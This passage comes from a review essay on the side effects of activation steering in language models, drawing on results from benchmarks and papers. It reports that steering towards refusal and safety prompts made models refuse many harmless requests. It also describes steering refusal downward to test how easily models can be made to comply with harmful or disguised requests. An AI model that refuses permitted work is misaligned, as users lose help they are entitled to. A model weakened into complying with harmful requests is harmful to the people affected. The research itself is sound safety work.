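To combine the eleven, Yang and colleagues compare the steered model with the unsteered one on each metric and divide the loss by the metric's range, which is 2 for relevance and fluency and 1 for the rest. A gain counts as a negative loss. The composite side effect is the average:

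composite = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

Suppose relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5, a loss of 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. MATH accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.54, a loss of 0.06, and false refusals drop from 10% to 6%, which counts as −0.04. If nothing else changes, the composite is 0.22 / 11 = 0.02.

In both models, no activation method expressed the target concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without also having larger composite side effects. The prompting baseline is a short instruction that another language model writes for each concept. One of the strongest steering methods, A-PSR, adds learned directions at every layer and adjusts the strength for each token. In the 9B model, it raised the concept mark by 1.30 out of a possible 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12. Stronger steering generally meant larger side effects, though methods that learned their intervention tended to balance the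 two better than those that did not.

A-PSR beat the prompt on AxBench's overall score, but it was no longer a clear winner once Yang and colleagues counted more kinds of damage, which a narrow score can miss. Prompting still isn't better in every respect, because A-PSR can push a concept further and its strength is adjustable.

In Wu and colleagues' original comparison, prompting had an average overall score of 0.89, compared with 0.24 for a mean-difference vector and 0.17 for directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many separate features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders but still relies on AxBench's ratings, so it doesn't address what those ratings leave out.

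At low strengths, some interventions improved scores unrelated to the target. Yang and colleagues examined this for MMLU in the 2B model by reversing the steering direction, and the gains disappeared or became losses. They conclude that the concept and the tested skill interact, since a gain that came from any small disturbance would have survived the reversal. But with so many methods and strengths, some small gains should also arise by chance, and those would disappear on reversal too. The gains that became losses are therefore the better evidence, and they suggest that a little transfer is possible, though only to a multiple-choice test.

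For most methods, side effects were larger in languages other than English. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength in English, then gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, so weaker Korean would not by itself count as a side effect. In the 2B model, they report that 13 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, had a clear overall benefit in English. Relevance fell more in the other languages for 11 of these methods, and fluency fell more for 9.

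The mean-difference vector raised the concept mark by 0.31 both in English and on average in the other languages. But relevance fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. With the prompting baseline, relevance fell by 0.11 in English and 0.20 in the other languages. An English-only test of the vector would have shown less than half of the damage it did in other languages.

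### What an average of eleven losses hides

A composite side effect of 0.12 could mean that every score fell by 12% of its range, or that two scores fell by 66% and the other nine not at all. The composite is the same in both cases, though the two models would be very different to use. Because gains count as negative losses, an improvement on one test can also hide a decline on another.

In Yang and colleagues' results for a subset of 50 concepts in English, the 9B model's relevance score fell by about 10% of its range with A-PSR, and its fluency score by about 5%. Both losses are smaller than the 12% average, so the losses were probably larger, on average, among the nine metrics that AxBench does not include.

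Weighting the metrics equally is also a choice. Social bias accounts for two of the eleven metrics and mathematics for one, which would make little sense for a tutoring program. To test whether the weights mattered, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method beat the prompting baseline on both concept expression and side effects. When every set of weights was equally likely, no method did in 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model. When the draws favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few metrics, these figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. The main result is therefore robust for someone who cares about many of these qualities, and somewhat less so for someone who cares about only one or two.

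However, reweighting can't account for qualities that have no metric. Creativity, diversity, moral judgement and behaviour over a long conversation have a weight of zero in all one million draws. A method's small losses on the eleven existing metrics don't give much confidence that its losses on these qualities would also be small, because the metrics don't agree well enough with one another. When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods by each metric, the rankings agreed only partly for the 2B model and better for the 9B model. False refusals were an exception, with weak or negative correlations with most of the other metrics. So even within SteerScope, a method's effect on knowledge or fluency is a poor guide to whether it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

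### Small models and topics

None of the five benchmarks tests a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and model size seems to affect the results. In AxBench, at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, the score for prompting rose from 0.70 in the 2B model to 1.08 in the 9B model, while the mean-difference vector's score barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.32. Larger models also have more abilities that steering can disrupt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the metrics agree better in the 9B model because it can solve harder problems that require several skills, and steering can disrupt those skills together. A 2B model that already fails such problems can't get much worse at them. Small losses in small models are therefore weak evidence that steering would do little harm to a much more capable one.

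AxBench and SteerScope also steer mostly towards topics. Both take their concepts from lists of sparse autoencoder features, which Wu and colleagues say are often skewed towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. The wider list includes business terms and error messages about file operations. The choice of concepts affects the side effects as well as the gains. A model that has to mention file errors while recommending a birthday present will almost inevitably give a less relevant answer. The prompting baseline tells the model to include the concept even when it seems out of context. Being honest doesn't require a model to go off topic, so the relevance losses in these benchmarks may overstate those from honesty steering. Honesty steering could cause other problems that topic steering doesn't, for example in fiction or role play, where a model has to write things that aren't true.

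SteerEval gives another reason not to carry the results over directly. Its mean-difference vectors roughly matched prompting on broad personality traits but failed when the target was specific wording. Xu and colleagues think this helps explain why prompting does so well on AxBench, whose concepts are often narrow. Honesty is a broad disposition, so the personality results may be the better guide to how well vectors can steer it. However, SteerEval excludes safety-critical behaviour and judges side effects only by instruction following and fluency.

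The two benchmarks that steer safety-related behaviour have the opposite gap. Ding and colleagues steer towards refusal and several other dispositions but use only multiple-choice questions. *SteeringSafety* reduces hallucination and bias, and it steers refusal only downwards, to test how easily a model can be made to comply with harmful requests. It omits steering towards refusal because earlier work found that this made models refuse all prompts, and because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful ones. So none of the five benchmarks steers a model towards honesty or refusal and then rates the quality of what it writes. That evidence has to come from studies of individual methods, such as Herbster and colleagues' tests with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

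## Why steering one behaviour changes others

The third premise is that steering does not worsen the other behaviours users value. There is little reason to expect this by default, because adding a vector to an activation changes everything that later layers compute from that activation, not just the target behaviour.

The toy model from the first section illustrates the simplest way this can happen. Steering added 0.5v = (1, 0, −0.5) to the activation h = (1, 0.5, −0.2), which became (2, 0.5, −0.7). Suppose a second behaviour depends on where the activation lies along another direction, w = (1, 0, 1), so that its score is the first number plus the third. That score was 0.8 before steering and is 1.3 afterwards. The second behaviour has risen by 0.5, although nobody meant to change it. In general:

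shift in the second behaviour = α(v · w)

The dot product v · w multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. It is zero only when the vectors are perpendicular. Researchers usually report overlap as cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. For v and w it is about 0.32.

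Because trait vectors can overlap, steering a model towards honesty can also weaken traits worth keeping. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steered a model away from sycophancy and also measured its warmth, a trait whose vector points in a similar direction. The sycophancy score fell from 85.0% to 46.0%, but warmth also fell, from 61.5% to 26.5%. When they steered against sycophancy and towards warmth at the same time, warmth reached only 30.0%. Removing the overlap between the two vectors raised it to 42.0%, so overlap seems to explain only part of the lost warmth.

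Overlap sometimes does little harm. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards nervousness changed carelessness, a correlated trait, only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. The overlap also depends on the layer being steered. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the vectors for the same two attributes can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so choosing a different layer may only replace one set of side effects with another.

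### Superposition

Some overlap between features may be unavoidable. A feature is any property that the model represents, such as a topic or a tone. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) sets out, a layer can represent many more features than it has dimensions. In three dimensions, only three directions can be mutually perpendicular, so a fourth has to overlap with at least one of them. In larger spaces, the overlaps can be much smaller. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, either positive or negative. A model could therefore represent a great many features with many tiny overlaps between them.

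Researchers have shown that superposition occurs in small artificial networks, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats it as a hypothesis for large language models. People believe it partly because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists other possible causes of this, including noise in training and features that are perpendicular to each other but not lined up with single neurons. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

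Recent work also raises doubts about how much neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

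Even if these estimates are right, they concern single neurons, while a steering vector usually changes thousands of activation values at once. Side effects can also occur without superposition. Warmth and sycophancy have much in common, so their vectors could overlap even in a model with enough dimensions to represent them separately.

### What later layers do to the change

Steering can cause a side effect even when the two vectors are perpendicular at the steered layer. In the toy model, if the second behaviour depends on (1, 0, 2) instead of w, this direction is perpendicular to v, and steering leaves the score unchanged at first, since 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0. But if a later layer adds half of the first number to the third, the change (1, 0, −0.5) becomes (1, 0, 0), and steering raises the score after that layer by 1.

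Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found two features in a real model that were both active on the word "green" and looked almost identical by the usual descriptions. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature fed into later features for writing colours as numerical codes. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed its answer to the code for blue.

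Training can also link two behaviours in a way that the overlap between their vectors doesn't capture. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such links by training Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters with two traits each. One character explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Without steering, the trained model showed little of either behaviour, but steering it towards the rubber-duck style made it discourage friendships in up to 70% of its answers. The same steering had no such effect on a model without the training.

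They then removed the part of the steering vector that lay along the direction for discouraging friendships. The rate still reached 60%. For the other two characters, it rose from 60% to 70% and fell from 90% to 80%. These are the highest rates across many layers and strengths, and the effect appeared only within limited ranges. The results therefore show that a side effect can remain after the overlap is removed, but not how often this would happen. By the same logic, a model trained on stories in which honest people are blunt might become blunter when steered towards honesty, even if the vector has no component along the bluntness direction.

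### Measuring side effects across 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered many behaviours one at a time and measured all the others to find out how common side effects are. Their list has 67 behaviours in seven groups: general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, support, creative writing and safety. They built a mean-difference vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, and kept the vector only if it moved that behaviour in the intended direction. This left 52 steerable behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

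A side effect can show up only if the prompt calls for the behaviour it affects. A model's answer to a request to book a flight, for example, reveals little about its storytelling. Ong and colleagues therefore used 16 prompts of each of six kinds: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing tasks and borderline-harmful requests. For each prompt, they generated four answers at each of five steering strengths, from negative to positive, all low enough that the text did not degenerate. An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

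To turn the scores into a single number for each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line for each prompt. Its slope is

β = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where s is the judge's score at strength α and ᾱ is the average strength. Suppose the strengths are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and that steering towards honesty gives average scores for originality of 2.0, 2.2, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.4. The slope is 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. The average slope over all 96 prompts is the cross-effect of honesty steering on originality. Multiplying it by the width of the range of strengths, which is 2 here, gives a total change of 0.4 points.

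About half of that total comes from steering away from honesty, so the most strongly steered model would be only about 0.2 points more original than the unsteered one. A slope can also fail to show a loss. If the scores were 2.0, 2.3, 2.4, 2.3 and 2.0, steering in either direction would make the writing less original, but the slope would be zero. Ong and colleagues found only mild curvature, but they looked for it in pairs that already had a significant slope, and a symmetrical loss would not produce one. A cross-effect near zero is therefore weak evidence that steering preserved the other behaviour.

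Side effects were common. Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% of pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B, or between 22 and 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Most of these changes were modest. Depending on the model, the median was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and 7% to 23% exceeded half a point. In a small control test, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so these effects are not just the result of disturbing the activations.

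The number of side effects depended heavily on which behaviour was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative (volunteering suggestions the user didn't ask for) affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

### Longer answers and opposite effects

A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explains about 64% of the variance in cross-effects. At one end of it, answers contain more initiative, more examples and more groundwork for the reader. At the other, they are short and punchy. Each cross-effect is then roughly the product of two numbers,

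Mᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢbⱼ

where aᵢ is how far steering behaviour i makes answers more elaborate and bⱼ is how strongly the score for behaviour j responds to elaboration. Ong and colleagues checked whether the judge simply scores these behaviours alike. In unsteered answers, the leading pattern explained no more than 10% of the variance, so the judge's habits are an unlikely cause. Nor is it just a matter of word count, since length accounted for at most 19% of the cross-effects.

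This pattern makes claims of transfer harder to assess. A vector that makes answers more elaborate will raise the scores for examples, explanations and initiative together. That could look like a general gain in helpfulness, even when users mostly want short answers. The pattern also suggests that crowding is not the main cause of side effects. If features overlapped arbitrarily for lack of room, we might expect scattered side effects, but these mostly follow a few shared patterns.

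Between 43% and 50% of the significant effects were mostly due to something other than the elaboration trade-off. Some of these may matter more for safety, because in the two Gemma models the trade-off accounted for a smaller share of the effects on core safety behaviours than of effects in general.

Side effects also often depend on which of two behaviours is steered. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. One plausible explanation is that a thorough answer has room for caveats, while an answer focused on doubts covers less of the subject. When Ong and colleagues split the prompts randomly in half, both effects kept their signs in both halves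 for at least 95% of the opposite-signed pairs in each model.

Cosine similarity can't predict such pairs, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. For behaviours left out of the fitting, plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in cross-effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. The best version differed between models, so a researcher could not have known which to use without measuring the side effects first.

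### From honesty and safety to other qualities

The fall in thoroughness is a direct example of a cost to honesty steering. A model that says more about what it doesn't know is more honest in one respect, but a user who wanted full coverage of a topic gets a worse answer. Other examples start from behaviours related to safety. They account for four of the nine strongest cross-effects that Ong and colleagues list for Gemma-3-4B:

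| Steered behaviour | Measured behaviour | Total change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Teaching the groundwork before a new idea | +0.92 |
| Explaining the policy behind a refusal | Punchiness of advertising copy | −0.89 |
| Adding security defences to code | Initiative | +0.92 |

The effects of steering a model to explain policies are consistent with a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. A model that gives its reasons at length also volunteers more advice and explains more background, but it writes less punchy advertising copy. This is evidence against the view that steering preserves creativity, at least for this kind of creative writing.

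The gains are weaker evidence of transfer because initiative helps a user looking for ideas but annoys one who asked for a single line of code. The scores also measure how clearly a behaviour appears rather than how well the model performs it, as with SteerEval's reasoning targets.

These are also the most extreme of 1,124 significant effects in the smallest of the three models, and the behaviours with the most side effects differed between models. The scoring is another reason for caution. A second LLM judge closely agreed with the first (rank correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement reached their threshold of 0.70 for only four, which did not include initiative, punchiness or teaching the groundwork.

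Reducing sycophancy might interfere with reasoning in a similar way. A model shouldn't abandon a correct answer just because a user objects, but it should change its mind when the user has a good argument. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) treats giving in to unsupported objections and updating rationally as separate behaviours, and argues that suppressing sycophancy can damage the ability to update. A test that measures only how often the model keeps its answer would count a drop in either behaviour as an improvement.

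Steering for a benign purpose, such as a particular style, can also unintentionally weaken safety behaviours such as refusal, as Ong and colleagues note. One common precaution is to check that a new vector has little cosine similarity to the direction for refusal. In their three models, however, this similarity had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. Low similarity therefore doesn't ensure safety, so researchers need to measure the side effects directly, as *SteeringSafety* does.

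### Predicting side effects before steering

Since it takes so many answers to measure every side effect, Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast them. Their method takes account of what later layers do to the change. From between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model, they estimate a matrix W that predicts the activations four or five layers later from those at the steered layer. They also find, for each behaviour j, a direction rⱼ along which the later activations best predict the judge's score. The forecast for steering behaviour i is

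M̂ᵢⱼ = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

The vector used to steer a behaviour differs from the direction used to read it, so the predicted side effects can differ depending on which behaviour is steered. For example, steering a model to be more thorough can be predicted to make it disclose uncertainty more, even when steering it to disclose uncertainty is predicted to make it less thorough.

Among the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right in 50% to 58%. Cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75% of cases on its own top tenth, and the differences between the two methods were too small to distinguish from chance. The method was more clearly useful for ranking the side effects of a new vector. Its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with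 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. The method also works for behaviours that have no usable steering vector.

The forecast is much worse at finding large effects. The top tenth of its predictions included only 18% to 23% of the effects that were actually in the largest tenth. An effect's size depends mostly on which behaviour is measured, because some behaviours respond to almost any steering. Ranking behaviours by their average response to earlier steering found the large effects more accurately, but this requires data from that steering. A forecast can therefore help a researcher decide what to test first, but it can't justify skipping the other tests.

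In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) studied 300 features that sparse autoencoders extracted from the activations of each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction to the activations and measured stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently this shifts next-token scores in the same direction across texts. Collateral is how many later features it disturbs, relative to the size of its effect on the output.

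Duan's explanation of collateral generalises the overlap formula. For a small change, the effect on a later feature j is approximately

Δuⱼ ≈ α(gⱼ · d)

where d is the direction added and gⱼ is the direction in which feature j is most sensitive to changes at the steered layer. This gⱼ already includes whatever the layers in between do, and it can vary from one text to another. If d overlaps with many such directions, steering disturbs many features.

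Duan forecast the number of disturbed features from statistics that are available before steering and take less compute, rather than computing these sensitivities. The statistics include how close other features' directions are to a feature's own, how often the feature is active together with others, and how strongly it directly affects the output words. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured number of disturbed features ranged from 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B.

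Duan then used the predictions to choose features that should steer cleanly and tested them on new texts. In GPT-2-small, the chosen features were more stable than those with the worst predictions (0.61 against 0.54) and had less collateral (3.5 against 4.0). In Llama-3.1-8B, collateral was about a quarter lower, but stability was not significantly better. In Pythia-70M only stability improved, and in Gemma-2-2B the only gain was a small reduction in collateral. Crowding was the best single predictor of collateral in GPT-2-small, while the direct effect on output words was the best in Llama-3.1-8B. Anyone using the method on a new model would have to fit and test it again.

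Information about later layers also helped Goel and colleagues predict which of several similar features would change an answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates in ten small groups, where a score of 0 meant always putting the right feature first and 0.5 meant guessing at random. Its average score was 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw the later features that each one feeds into. This modest gain comes from a preliminary test, and it concerns the intended effect of steering more than its side effects.

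Of these methods, only the one by Ong and colleagues predicts side effects on what a model writes. Duan counts disturbances among internal features, but steering could cause few of these and still make the model's advice worse, or cause many without changing anything a user would notice.

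## Effects on helpfulness

An answer is helpful to the extent that it meets the need that led the user to ask. A parent who asks how much paracetamol a feverish two-year-old can have needs the right dose for the child's weight, the time to wait between doses and the signs that mean calling a doctor. A fluent answer might give the wrong dose, and a relevant one might explain how paracetamol works without giving a dose. A compliant model attempts an answer instead of refusing, but the answer may be wrong. An agreeable model might only sympathise with the parent.

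A model that doesn't tell a parent the dose of a medicine when asked can still do well on the usual safety tests. "I have no comment" would count as truthful on TruthfulQA, and a flat refusal to discuss medicines would not lower a harmlessness score, because that score comes only from harmful requests. Declining to answer is sometimes right, though. Li and colleagues give "I have no comment" as the reference answer to a question for which LLaMA had made something up, and that reply is more useful to the user than a made-up answer.

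People can also like a model more without finding it more helpful. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-70B towards or away from seeking a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion and personal interest. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation. The relationship-seeking versions outscored the relationship-avoiding ones by 7.4 points for being engaging and 5.4 for being likeable, but by only 0.2 for being helpful (95% interval −1.9 to 2.3).

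The narrow interval rules out a large difference in perceived helpfulness. But the comparison is between two directions of steering, so it doesn't show whether either was as helpful as the unsteered model. Helpfulness ratings stayed stable, while the friendlier model's advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, so a single short conversation would have made that model look better than it did later.

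### Measuring helpfulness

Running a trial like this for every steering vector would be expensive, so researchers mostly use cheaper substitutes. One is the pairwise win rate. AlpacaEval gives two models the same 805 instructions, and an LLM judge estimates the probability that the first model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The second model is usually a version of GPT-4, but Herbster and colleagues use the unsteered model, so a win rate below 50% means the judge rated the steered answers worse on average.

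The judge tends to favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. A steering vector that only makes answers longer could therefore raise the win rate, which matters because Ong and colleagues found a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers.

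To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(win) = logistic(m + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + d)

Here m is the difference between the two models, ΔL is how much longer the evaluated answer is than its rival, s is the standard deviation of these length differences, φ is the strength of the length effect, and d adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting ΔL to 0 gives the estimated win rate if both answers were the same length. If m and d are 0, φ is 0.6 and the evaluated answer is one standard deviation longer, the predicted win rate is logistic(0.6 × 0.76), or 61%. The corrected win rate is 50%, because the whole advantage came from length.

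The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. That correlation comes from ranking 38 models, many of them far apart in ability, so it doesn't show that AlpacaEval can detect a small difference between a model and its steered copy. The corrected score also leaves out any harm done by the length itself. If steering puts four paragraphs of background before the paracetamol dose, the correction scores the answer as though it were shorter.

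*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a test of short conversations. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics, and each question has one follow-up. The first turn might ask for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the second for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. An LLM judge gives each answer a single score from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

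The judge gives only one number, so extra detail can make up for lower accuracy. Averaging over categories also makes a loss in one category look smaller. If steering lowered the writing scores by 2 points and left the other seven categories unchanged, the overall score would fall by only 0.25. The judge can also miss errors. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. Current judges are much better at mathematics, but many of the steering results below come from older ones.

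A third measure is how often a model refuses harmless requests, such as XSTest's question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. It catches an obvious failure to help, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers the model does give or distinguish a bare refusal from one that offers something useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) combines steering towards refusal with steering towards a constructive alternative, and a count of refusals wouldn't show whether the second part worked.

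Many steering papers use none of these measures and report only MMLU, which is a poor substitute. Zheng and colleagues point out that people strongly prefer chat models to the base models they were trained from, yet scores on benchmarks like MMLU don't effectively distinguish the two. If MMLU scores can fail to reflect a gain in helpfulness this large, they could also fail to reflect a loss from steering.

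### Truthful answers that say less

Li and colleagues recognised this problem in 2023 and did not rely on truthfulness alone. Their main score is the proportion of true answers multiplied by the proportion of informative ones, as marked by two fine-tuned GPT-3 models. The rise from 32.5% to 65.1% that they report for Alpaca is a rise in this combined score. Dividing it by the truthfulness score recovers the informativeness that they don't list separately:

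| Model | Truthful (%) | Informative (%, derived) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 97 → 89 | 30.5 → 43.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99 → 98 | 32.5 → 65.1 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 93 → 84 | 51.5 → 74.0 |

Alpaca became twice as truthful with almost no loss of informativeness. In Vicuna, another chat model built on LLaMA, the share of uninformative answers rose from 7% to 16%. The combined score for truthfulness and informativeness still rose in all three models, which counts in favour of steering. This is limited evidence of greater helpfulness, because an answer can be true and informative without telling the user what they wanted to know.

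The result also depends on steering strength. As Li and colleagues increased it, LLaMA answered "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score rose and then fell. Truthfulness alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a design. When they steered individually chosen activation values instead of whole attention heads, truthfulness was higher (55.3% against 45.1%), but the combined score was lower (39.2% against 42.3%). Dividing the combined score by truthfulness shows that about 71% of the answers were informative when they steered individual values and 94% when they steered whole heads.

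Prompting did better than steering on LLaMA-7B. Adding example questions and answers to the prompt raised the combined score to 49.5%, the same as the truthfulness score, compared with 43.5% for steering. Using both methods gave a combined score of 51.4%.

Some of the gains carried over to other factual tests. Using the directions and strength they had found on TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which uses real Google queries, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. Both scores measure how often the model picked the true answer from a list. Someone who asks a factual question would probably benefit, but nobody in this experiment rated written answers to the Google queries.

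### Refusing more, and refusing less

Steering towards refusal has a more direct cost for users. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. They looked for features that were active while it refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, chose the one that most reliably increased refusals, and held its activation at a fixed high value. They tested the values 10 and 12, and compared them with a system prompt telling the model to consider safety before responding. All figures are percentages:

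| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | Safe requests refused (XSTest) | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Steered, value 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Steered, value 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

On Wild Guard, which includes harmless requests written to look like attempts to trick the model, the unsteered model refused unsafe requests 52 percentage points more often than safe ones. With steering, the gap was 50 points at the lower steering value and 28 at the higher one. Steering made the model refuse more requests of both kinds without making it better at distinguishing them. At the higher value, it refused more than two-thirds of the safe requests.

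The safety prompt preserved accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), but it made Phi-3 Mini refuse more than half of XSTest's safe questions, a higher rate than under either steering setting. It also did much less than steering to stop unsafe answers on Wild Guard. O'Brien and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern when they steered Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals on Wild Guard rose from 59.8% to 80.0% for unsafe requests and from 3.1% to 11.9% for safe ones.

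Steering in the other direction can reduce these false refusals. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish efficacy, whether the target behaviour changes, from specificity, whether anything else does. They divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated skills are preserved. Control specificity means that a closely related behaviour, here refusing harmful requests, stays the same. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also persists when an attacker disguises the request.

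They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The examples used to find the vectors included refusals of harmful requests, so that the vectors would leave those alone. The table shows the results for a mean-difference vector on the hard subset of OR-Bench and on MMLU:

| Model | Harmless requests answered (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 → 58 | 55 → 48 |
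| Qwen-2.5-7B | 52 → 86 | 62 → 59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 → 95 | 49 → 50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35 → 54 | 29 → 29 |

Safety on plainly worded harmful requests moved by between −8 and +4 points. Against disguised requests, safety fell in all four models.

Answering more harmless questions helps users if the answers are sound, but the efficacy score doesn't measure soundness. It counts any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, which can be misleading. With one of the other methods, a vector trained directly on example answers, Qwen's compliance on another set of harmless requests rose from 84% to 88%, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 62% to 33% and its text became much less fluent.

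The evidence that steering preserved general skills is also weaker than it looks. Goyal and Daumé report no statistically significant loss except with the trained vector on Qwen. But with 500 questions per test, chance alone could produce differences of roughly 6 points if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Llama-3.1-8B's 7-point fall would fail any of Raj's preservation budgets, whether or not it is statistically significant. Gemma scored zero on GSM8K before steering, largely because it didn't follow the required answer format, so its score could not fall. Goyal and Daumé did find similar performance with more lenient marking.

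### Wrong answers and incoherent ones

Steering can make a model less helpful by making its answers less accurate, even if the model never refuses. O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered Phi-3 Mini refused no benchmark questions, so false refusals don't explain its lower scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Its accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including mathematics, and it became much more likely to choose option C.

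To test whether refusal itself caused the damage, the researchers steered with a feature for Western philosophy instead. In some cases benchmark accuracy fell at least as much, and the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This suggests the damage came more from this way of steering than from any inherent conflict between safety and ability. It doesn't show how much damage a mean-difference vector would do.

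*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) found large losses with Auto Steer, a commercial tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The tool takes a plain description such as "be funny", generates contrasting examples and picks sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them. The study applied it to Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini rated the coherence of each response from 1 to 5, and also rated how well the response showed the requested behaviour.

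| Model and method | Behaviour (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unsteered | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1 |
| 8B, prompted | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2 |
| 8B, steered | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3 |
| 70B, unsteered | 3.09 | 4.94 | 85.5 |
| 70B, prompted | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9 |
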